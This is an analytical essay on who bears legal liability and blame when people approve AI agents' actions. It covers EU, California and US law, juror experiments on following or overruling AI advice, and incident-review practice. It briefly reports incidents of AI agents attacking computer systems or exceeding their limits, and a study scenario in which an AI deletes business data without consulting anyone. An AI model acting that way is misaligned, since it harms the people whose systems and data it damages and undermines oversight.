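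Approval matters more when the approver is also the victim. A man who lets an agent delete his own photographs may receive less compensation, or none, if he was at fault. Whether he was at fault could depend on what his screen showed and how many harmless requests he had already approved. A good confirmation step might also help the manufacturer argue that the agent was safe enough. But a court must consider the product's foreseeable use, which includes people approving some requests without reading them.

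### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Claims against a careless approver or employer need a different legal basis. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the system did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

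A recital in the proposal, an introductory paragraph explaining the law's purpose, excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it. The Commission thought victims in such cases could trace the harm to the person in the ordinary way. The directive would therefore not have covered an engineer who typed in a suggested command herself. It would probably have covered an engineer who approved an agent's action, because that action came between her approval and the harm. The directive never became law, so national rules on fault apply to both engineers. Under those rules, a careless approval can make a person or her employer liable, and failing to organise the oversight that the AI Act requires could be evidence of carelessness.

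European politicians disagree about whether to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. Several other members have called the recent incidents with AI agents evidence of such gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may well make companies more careful, but a fine under it goes to the authorities and doesn't repay a customer for lost records.

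### California's rule on autonomous AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It removes one defence by barring a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

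AB 316 doesn't make anybody strictly liable, so Ruth's customers would still have to prove that someone was careless. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or point to someone else's fault. Ines could defend herself by showing that she made the backup check, but not by blaming the agent.

California bars a developer from blaming its agent's autonomy, whether or not anyone approved the action. But the approval can affect who pays. The developer may still argue that Ruth was at fault for approving the change without checking it, and a court may then put part of the cost on her employer. A careless approval is therefore more useful to a developer in California than under Article 13 in the EU.

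Srinivasan (2026) thinks AB 316 reflects a simple picture in which a developer builds a system, a company deploys it and a user directs it. If three agents from different companies each contribute to a loss, banning the excuse that "the AI did it" doesn't help a court determine which company was at fault. Srinivasan proposes requiring records that can be used to trace what happened.

### The American debate in 2026

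American politicians began to argue seriously about liability after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked computer systems or otherwise exceeded their limits. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the main dispute is whether companies should be strictly liable for what their agents do, or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions.

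Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, thinks existing law should come first. On 25 September 2026, he objected to descriptions of agents that "break loose" with wills of their own. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems were following instructions. He also suggested that the FTC could use its powers over undisclosed data breaches against AI developers. Hennis notes that Ferguson was speaking at a conference and that his remarks are not a rule.

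Comparing the AI to a tool works well for an engineer who orders a deletion, but less well when a person gives a general goal and the agent chooses a harmful way to reach it, as in Carro and Lagnado's story of an AI told only to make money. An approver like Ruth is a third case, since she agreed to the change but didn't think of it. Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails suggests that the details of such a case would matter. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied. He also reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluation group METR.

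Some gaps remain even if agents are tools. The main US hacking law requires a person to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, a prosecutor may find no one who had that intention. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil fears an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. Stanciuc adds that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is responsible. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, wrote in December that essential gaps persist, especially for developers.

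Proving fault is another obstacle. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. It also says that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the underlying model. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) cites the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's point that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. But they can still determine whether Ines's employer or the developer ends up paying.

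EU law also has a gap for harm during testing. A manufacturer isn't liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose unreleased agent damages somebody's computer may therefore not be liable under the directive, though the owner could still bring a fault-based claim under national law.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gaps in American law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. An older proposal, the AI LEAD Act, also covers deployers, the companies that use AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a deployer would be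 liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Deployers could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Ruth's approval was careless, but it was neither a modification nor intentional misuse, so under this bill the developer would probably be liable for her loss if its agent was defective.

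### What each rule encourages

Negligence law encourages companies to check changes carefully, but not to avoid changes that aren't worth the risk. Suppose a database change is worth only $600. Checking it costs $200 and still leaves an expected loss of $1,000, so nobody should make the change. But a company that checks carefully isn't negligent, so it gains $400 while its customers bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the company would have to cover their losses too. It would expect to lose $600 overall, so it wouldn't make the change.

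Strict liability works badly if it falls on the individual approver. Ines gets no share of the $3,000 from a normal change, so approving it after the check would cost her $1,000 on average and refusing would cost her nothing. She would refuse everything, and her company would lose $1,800 of expected value each time. The liability should fall on whoever gets the benefit and can change how the work is done.

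| Rule | Approver | Employer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Make the checks a court would expect, and record them | Train and supervise staff, but accept any risk that remains after reasonable care | Take reasonable care, and give users warnings and approval prompts |
| Strict liability for the company using the agent | Follow the employer's rules | Check, and refuse changes that aren't worth their full risk | Offer safer agents, if customers will pay for them |
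| EU product liability | No direct incentive, except when approving actions that affect one's own property | Avoid substantially modifying the agent | Fix defects and keep the software updated |
| California's AB 316 | Keep evidence of care, since blaming the agent won't work | The same, and ask what the developer knew | Build carefully, and collect evidence of other people's fault |
| Criminal penalties for serious harm | Avoid extreme risks, or refuse too much | Protect managers as well as the public | Avoid acts that could show intention or recklessness |

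Lawfare argues on economic grounds that developers should bear more of the cost, because they choose the training data and safeguards and can spread the cost through their prices. That argument is convincing for a flaw that every customer faces, but less so for Ruth's backup, which only her company could test. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A developer that finds a flaw also creates evidence that a future claimant could use. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate.

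Several of these rules reward developers and employers for obtaining a nominal sign-off. Suppose a developer faces $10,000 of expected liability. Adding an approval prompt that prevents no harm is still worth $2,000 to the developer if it shifts 20% of that liability to the user's company. An employer can similarly shift blame to its staff by making Tariq click through a list of account freezes that he has no time to examine, then disciplining him for a mistaken one.

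The prompt also has some legal value when consumers use agents to make purchases. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that liability in these cases will depend partly on the authority the consumer delegated and on the confirmations in the agent's workflow. A court could reasonably treat a clear confirmation as real permission, but it should not assume that someone who confirmed sixty actions in an hour considered each one carefully.

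In the EU, Article 13 removes much of this incentive when the approver and the victim are different people, because the approver's carelessness can't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The incentive remains for agents that people use on their own files at home. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, as interface describes it, moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough. A similar rule for AI agents would make liability depend on how much the agent decides for itself, which a developer couldn't change by adding an approval button. A court applying negligence law can achieve part of this by asking whether the approver had the information, time and power to refuse. If Tariq had none of these, his approval shouldn't reduce what anyone else owes.

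## How jurors judge people who followed or overruled an AI

In American negligence cases, a jury often decides whether someone took reasonable care. The closest experiments involve doctors and judges who receive advice from an AI or a simpler algorithm and then make the decision themselves. Approving an agent's action is different, but jurors would face much the same question about an approver.

### An unusual cancer dose

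Legal scholars had warned that doctors who follow unusual advice from an AI risk liability, because malpractice law favours standard treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses an AI to recommend drug doses. The AI recommends either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose. In every version, the patient is harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

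*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. To approximate these experts, the researchers recruited 248 physicians from four German academic hospitals, and 1,358 ordinary German adults for comparison.

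| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the physicians' highest rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

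Refusing unusual AI advice did not protect doctors. In 2020, a doctor who received such advice scored 5.09 for accepting it and 4.55 for returning to the standard dose, so the scholars' warning looks mostly wrong. Doctors scored lowest when they overruled an AI that had recommended standard care.

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, following the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. In 2023, it raised the rating by 0.42. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their US result as a replication, and the effect was in the same direction, but it was about two thirds smaller. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the slightly different wording of the question may have mattered.

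The German physicians were more lenient than the laypeople, but they too gave their lowest ratings to doctors who rejected standard advice. So roughly the same pattern seems to hold where experts decide. The evidence is limited, though, because only about 62 physicians read each version, and they may have had little experience as court experts.

### A brain bleed that the AI had flagged

Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI. A 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues did. In it, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or the patient's family.

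| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overruling a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist. Agreeing with a mistaken one made no significant difference compared with having no AI at all.

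Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathize more with someone who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That may be right, but the radiologist doesn't obviously deserve the extra sympathy. If half of an AI's flags are false, a flagged scan still has a 50% chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again.

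The 2026 follow-up *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested whether the way a radiologist uses the AI affects how people judge her. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled the AI's correct flag, after which the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when she had read it both before and after seeing the result.

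The second radiologist made the same mistake on both readings but was judged less harshly. This could be reasonable, since two readings are more careful than one. But the experiment doesn't show whether people were rewarding the extra reading or the independent opinion. AJMC (2026) says nobody knows whether reading twice also helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

### Judges who released a drunk driver

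The legal scholar Harry Surden predicted a similar penalty for judges. A judge who released a defendant against an algorithm's advice would look reckless if the defendant reoffended, while one who followed the advice could point to the score. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, using a scenario in which a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation and the driver then kills a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge decides alone, follows an algorithm that recommended probation, or overrules one that recommended prison.

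In two US samples totalling 2,765 people, participants blamed the judge about 9% more when the judge followed the algorithm than when the judge decided alone, and about 6% more when the judge overruled it. The difference between following and overruling was not significant. A third sample of 1,423 people showed no significant differences. Advice from an algorithm had much the same effect as advice from a probation officer.

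People disagreed somewhat in ways the averages don't show. When the judge overruled the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than people with the least. When the judge followed the algorithm, some people seemed to think the judge had handed over a decision the judge should have made.

The difference from radiology may arise because a bleed is already on the scan when the radiologist reads it. Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse the person who missed it. A future car crash isn't visible in the same way. If this explanation is right, Ruth's case is closer to the radiologist's, at least if her backup was already corrupt when she approved the change.

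### Dividing fault when the AI can't have any

Ozer's participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame for the judge. But when a jury has to divide fault into percentages, any share it takes from one party has to go to another.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company deploying it. Each juror judged two of four cases. In one case, an AI system deletes business data on a shared server after the server's manager ignored two emails recommending backups. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone.

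The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked for a new division. Across the four cases, jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 of the usable answers. In 71 of these, some of the AI's share went to the user, the victim or both, rather than all of it going to the company. Much of this was rescaling, which raises everyone's percentage when one party drops out. But in 26 answers, the user or victim received more than rescaling would explain. For instance, one juror first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The juror then gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, lowering the company's share even though its AI could no longer be assigned any fault.

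The person who approves an AI's action is often its user, so she may end up with fault that jurors would rather have given to the AI. But none of the four cases included a person approving the AI's action, and an approval might well increase the user's share of the fault.

Jurors rarely changed their findings to get around a legal rule. When they learned how their fault percentages would affect compensation, only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed the victim's right to it. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to let him recover something, but gave the same reasons as before.

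### Professionals who knew how the story ended

Every doctor and judge in these experiments made a decision that ended in harm, so the results show whom people blame after bad luck, but not how much the luck itself affects their judgment. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that a malpractice claim requires an injury, but people can judge whether a decision was reasonable even when no one was hurt.

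In a small experiment reported in *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), 59 students read about a doctor who made a correct or incorrect diagnosis, with or without a computer aid. When the doctor used the aid, the students rated the decision less favourably after a correct diagnosis and less harshly after an incorrect one. This hints that using a computer reduces both credit and blame. But a wrong diagnosis is not necessarily bad luck, and the experiment did not compare following the aid with overruling it.

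Better evidence that results sway professionals comes from a study without any AI. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, recruited 1,729 members of two insolvency associations. The paper describes them all as legal professionals, but they included accountants, bankers and business consultants as well as 912 lawyers and 73 judges. Still, more than four in five said they investigated or decided liability in their work.

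Participants read about a new chief executive with a risky plan to save a failing company. In the second of two experiments, they rated the plan from 1 (very good) to 7 (very bad). The average rating was 2.53 among those who read that the company survived, 3.63 among those who didn't know the result and 4.46 among those who read that it went bankrupt. Learning of the bankruptcy also raised the average estimate of how likely bankruptcy had been from 34% to 42%. Some of this effect could be reasonable, because a plan's success is evidence that it was good.

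The bankruptcy's effect on judgments of legal responsibility is less certain. In the first experiment, it raised the average rating from 2.39 to 2.82 on a seven-point scale. In the second, it made no significant difference, but the people who didn't know the result had to imagine the bankruptcy before rating responsibility, so the two groups were judging nearly the same thing.

Bankruptcy lowered ratings of the plan almost twice as much among professionals who believed strongly in free will as among those who believed in it weakly. Strohmaier and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the effect comes from a wish to blame, as Alicke argued. Professional experience evidently doesn't remove the effect of knowing the result, though the paper also cites research in which judges managed to ignore the result.

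### A design that would measure the luck

Suppose an agent proposes one of two methods for moving a company's records. An engineer either approves the proposal or overrules it and uses the other method. Participants learn that each method has a 10% chance of losing the data through a random disk failure and have to repeat this figure before continuing. The disk then fails or keeps working. Since the risk is the same for both methods, a loss doesn't show that the agent was right or wrong.

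Each participant reads one of the four versions and rates how reasonable the engineer's decision was. If *R* is the average rating, the effect of luck is:

- after following the agent: *E*₁ = *R*(followed, no loss) − *R*(followed, loss)
- after overruling it: *E*₂ = *R*(overruled, no loss) − *R*(overruled, loss)

If *E*₂ is larger than *E*₁, overruling an AI exposes a person to luck more than following it does. Tobia's and Tacconelli's experiments measured ratings only after a loss, so they can't be used to calculate either effect. They also can't show whether people get extra credit when they overrule an AI and turn out to be right, which might offset some of the blame when they turn out to be wrong.

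Versions without an agent would show whether involving one changes the effect of luck. Versions in which the engineer skips an easy check would separate people like Ruth from people like Ines. The basic experiment would need about 800 people, fewer than Tobia and colleagues analysed, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between *E*₁ and *E*₂.

### When agreeing is safer than being right

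An approver's legal risk depends on how likely harm is as well as on how jurors would judge her afterwards. Suppose she disagrees with an AI in 1,000 cases. Following it would harm 10 people, while trusting her own judgment would harm 8. If jurors react as they did in the brain-bleed case, and nobody recorded her doubts, about half would find against her after she followed the AI and 72.9% after she overruled it. With one juror deciding each case, she could expect

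- 10 × 0.50 = 5 findings against her if she follows the AI
- 8 × 0.729 ≈ 5.8 if she overrules it.

So she is legally safer following the AI, even though two more people are harmed. Overruling it becomes legally safer only if doing so reduces harm by more than about 31%, or about 19% in the cancer case. These figures are only illustrative, because one person's survey answer is not a verdict and many injured people never sue.

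Disclosing the AI's error rates hardly changes this incentive. In the brain-bleed case, disclosure lowered the chance of an adverse finding to 34% for agreeing with the AI and 48.8% for overruling it, so overruling would still have to reduce harm by about 30%. Reading the scan twice looks more promising. In that experiment, the chance of an adverse finding for overruling the AI was 52.9%, compared with 50% for agreeing with a mistaken AI, so overruling would have to reduce harm by only about 5%, though the two figures come from separate studies.

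The clearest evidence for defensive agreement comes from Pezzo's second experiment, with 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates. Participants found less fault with a doctor who followed a computer aid against his own opinion than with one who used no aid. They blamed a doctor who defied the aid about as much as one who had none. In Bernstein's study, participants penalized overruling the AI, and agreeing with it gave no clear protection. The two studies differ on whether using an AI helps or hurts, but in both, following it was safer than overruling it. In Ozer's study, following the AI did not protect judges.

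Decision makers may defer to a recommendation even when doing so doesn't protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases. Albright thinks the judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation.

Ruth has less reason than Tariq to agree with the AI defensively, because refusing the database change would have left the old system working. If Tariq refuses to freeze an account and a thief empties it, the log will contain a warning that he overruled. If he freezes an innocent customer's account, he can point to the risk score. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes a similar incentive for radiologists in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and says it leads to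 anxiety and extra tests for patients.

An approver who follows the AI despite believing it is wrong may be safer in court, but she is more to blame than one who agreed with it. A jury can't tell them apart if neither wrote anything down. When a mistake would be serious, Tariq's employer could give him time to form his own judgment and have him record it before he sees the AI's recommendation.

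## Reviewing incidents and near misses fairly

A jury usually hears about an approval only after something has gone wrong. But an employer can choose which approvals to review, what the reviewer knows and when to ask about fault, and all three choices affect how much the judgment depends on luck.

### The four steps of a review

Before anyone repairs anything, the company should save the request as the approver saw it. For Ruth, that means the wording of the plan, the buttons below it, how long it stayed on her screen and how many requests she had already handled that day. A software update may change the screen within a week, and then nobody can reconstruct what she saw. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds the agent's activity logs, the system's documentation and information about the tools the agent used.

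European law will impose a related duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the incident's causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives changes to log files as an example. Any company can follow the same rule by copying the logs before it fixes the agent.

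Next, an engineer who doesn't know the result reads the file and judges how risky the request looked, what was worth checking, and whether it was reasonable to approve. Hiding the result protects these judgments from the outcome effect, but only if the file doesn't reveal what happened. A reviewer who receives files only after losses will soon work out that every file involves a loss. The company can prevent this by mixing in ordinary approvals. If it adds 56 losses to 500 approvals chosen at random, only about one file in ten involves a loss.

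In a firm of twelve people, everyone will have heard about the lost database. The firm could send the case file to an outside engineer who hasn't heard, or have its own reviewer write out both possible outcomes before judging. In Kneer and Skoczeń's tests, writing out both outcomes reduced the effect of the actual outcome on people's judgments.

The company then reveals the result and looks for causes in the system. The loss is useful at this stage because it shows which safeguards failed. The company asks why the software let Ruth approve the change before anyone had tested the backup, why there was only one backup, and how long it had been corrupt. The reviewer should not lower the rating of Ruth's decision because of the loss alone, and should have to name a new fact about what she knew or could have known.

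The review considers individual fault last because the findings from earlier steps can change that judgment. Suppose the saved screen shows "backup verified" in green, but the software had checked only that the file existed. A manager who disciplined Ruth on the first morning would have punished her for trusting her employer's software.

### Aviation, just culture and blameless reviews

Aviation provides a model for investigating causes separately from blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still pursue fault in separate proceedings. US law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages.

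The last step draws on "just culture", an approach the psychologist James Reason helped popularise in the 1990s. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, later divided conduct into three kinds, each with its own response. The examples below apply these categories to a skipped or failed backup check.

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | She tests the wrong backup because two files have nearly the same name | Support her, and rename the files |
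| Risky habit | She skips the check because her whole team does and nothing has gone wrong | Coach her, and find out why the team skips it |
| Recklessness | She knows that last week's backups failed, and skips the check to leave early | Discipline her |

A person's row doesn't depend on whether the data was lost. Ruth and Omar both skipped the check, and we would have to ask each of them why before choosing between the second and third rows.

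Reason also recommended a "substitution test", in which the reviewer considers whether another person with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If one engineer in five skips the check, the test counts against Ruth, because most engineers would have made it. The test is misleading when a bad habit is nearly universal. If nine engineers in ten skip the check, the test clears almost everyone, and the company should look at whoever let that become normal.

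Software companies adopted the blameless review, often called a blameless postmortem, to get complete accounts of failures. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in 2012 that engineers who expect punishment leave out details needed to understand how a failure happened. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* tells reviewers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had.

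### The objection that real fault goes unpunished

If reviewers took Google's assumption literally, they would clear Ruth before the review began, even though she had the information she needed and did the wrong thing with it. A company that never acknowledges such errors is unfair to engineers who spend time on every check, and it evades customers' questions about who was responsible. Saying "the system failed" can also protect a manager who set an impossible workload, because it obscures the manager's part in designing that system.

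The usual reply is that a blameless review decides what to fix, while someone else can decide separately whether to discipline anyone. Fear of punishment also keeps information from the company. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. If fear halved the reports from people, a company with similar figures might never learn of roughly 19% of its incidents.

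The reply is good as long as the company keeps the two processes separate. If the same manager runs Ruth's blameless review and her disciplinary hearing, she has good reason not to speak freely in the review. It also helps to say in advance which mistakes people can report without being punished. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for deliberate violations or crimes. A company could make the same promise to engineers who report their own mistakes, and exclude anyone who knowingly took a serious risk or altered the log.

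Reviewers can still find in the second step that an approval was careless. The company can use that finding about the decision to fix the process, even if it never disciplines anyone.

### Reviewing losses and auditing approvals

Which approvals a company reviews matters as much as how it reviews them. In the earlier example, people skip the check on 2,000 of 10,000 approvals. About 56 of the 10,000 end in a loss, and 40 of those losses follow a skipped check. A company that reviews only losses therefore misses 1,960 careless approvals, including Omar's, and puts 16 careful people under suspicion.

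The company could also check the logs of 500 approvals chosen at random. Suppose a full review of a loss costs $2,000 in staff time and reading one log costs $25.

| | Review all 56 losses | Audit 500 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Careless approvals found | 40 | about 100 |
| Careless approvals missed | 1,960 | about 1,900 |
| Careful approvals examined | 16 | about 400 |
| Total cost | $112,000 | $12,500 |
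| Cost per careless approval found | $2,800 | $125 |

The random audit finds more than twice as many careless approvals as reviews triggered by losses, at about a ninth of the cost. It also examines many more people who were careful, but nobody has a reason to suspect them because the audit selects people at random rather than after a loss.

Even so, the audit misses 95% of the careless approvals. It is mainly useful for measuring how common they are. From 500 logs, the company can estimate that approvers skip the check 20% of the time, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. If it looked only at losses, it would know of 40 careless approvals in 10,000 and might think the rate was 0.4%. At 20%, the sensible response is probably to make the software run the check itself. Running it on the 2,000 approvals that now go unchecked would cost $400,000 and prevent about 36 losses totaling $18 million.

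The audit can't replace loss reviews because it would miss most losses that followed a proper check. Only 16 of the 10,000 approvals led to such a loss, and a random sample of 500 has a 44% chance of including none. These losses are the most likely to reveal a problem nobody knew about, such as a type of backup that passes its test and fails a day later.

Auditing also makes an engineer more likely to be caught skipping checks. An engineer who skips the check ten times a year has an 18% chance of causing at least one loss. If the company audits one approval in twenty, the chance that a loss or an audit exposes at least one skipped check rises to 51%.

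An audit depends on good logs. If careful engineers forget to record one check in twenty, about 20 of the 400 careful approvals in the sample will look careless. The company should ask the engineer before it counts a missing entry as a skipped check.

### Near misses that feel like success

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but by chance did not. A company can learn from the warning without suffering the damage, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations often learn the wrong lesson because they count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose mission had narrowly escaped failure about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded.

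In another study, everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph describing near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. The near misses made the danger feel smaller.

How people interpret a near miss seems to affect their risk-taking a great deal. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier on Security, 2015) quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and became more cautious when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

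Suppose Omar's manager thinks it equally likely that an unchecked change has a 2% risk or a 0.2% risk. One change that works lowers the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 49.5%, so Omar's success should barely reassure the manager. Then suppose someone discovers by accident that his backup was corrupt all along, and that such discoveries are ten times as common at the higher risk. The probability of the higher risk rises to 91%. A manager who hears only that "the change went fine" will therefore underestimate the risk.

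A company should decide what counts as a near miss by the risk taken, not by whether anyone had a scare. It should record an approval that skipped a worthwhile check even if nothing unusual happened afterwards.

### Correcting the wrong part of the system

A company that tries to learn from a loss may also change the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, March 2026), 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. A round lasted up to seven minutes, so players made several choices before seeing the final score.

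Scores depended mainly on when players sent out defenders, and players did best when they did so late and gradually. Yet after a bad round, many players who had attacked early switched to attacking later and didn't change their defence. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser. After a good round, players changed much less, including those with a poor strategy.

The study is suggestive at best. The researchers inferred blame from changes in strategy and did not analyse the players' own explanations. The strategy that counted as best was the one that had scored highest in these games. No group saw the effect of each choice immediately, so we can't tell whether the delay caused the mistake.

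A company could easily blame the wrong agent when one agent plans a database change and another carries it out. The team sees only the missing data and may replace the agent that acted last. It would be better to rerun the change on a copy of the database, replacing one agent at a time, and to do this several times because agents vary from one run to the next.

### What the reporting rules count

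An internal review can cover every near miss, but most legal reporting duties begin only once somebody has suffered harm.

| Rule | Who reports | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Only as background to a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Covered only for certain kinds of deception by a model |
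| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Same definition as California's |

The duty to report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers any "serious incident", which includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty starts on the same postponed dates as the Act's oversight rules, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The European Commission notes in its draft guidance that the Act doesn't require anyone to report lesser incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could have caused harm but didn't.

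Luck can decide whether a provider has to report. Suppose a high-risk AI system corrupts a hospital's patient records. Under the draft guidance, essential records that nobody can reliably restore are a sign of irreversible disruption, which a provider must report within two days. If an old copy happens to survive, the disruption may not count as irreversible, and the provider might have nothing to report even though its system behaved the same way.

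Human approval doesn't necessarily remove the duty. In an example from the draft guidance, an AI analyzes a medical scan incorrectly, which leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The AI's analysis counts as an indirect cause of the harm, even though the doctor made the decision.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, a provider includes data on near misses if they seem connected to a serious incident. A near miss on its own requires no report. The Commission also says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and aviation treats pilots' reports the same way.

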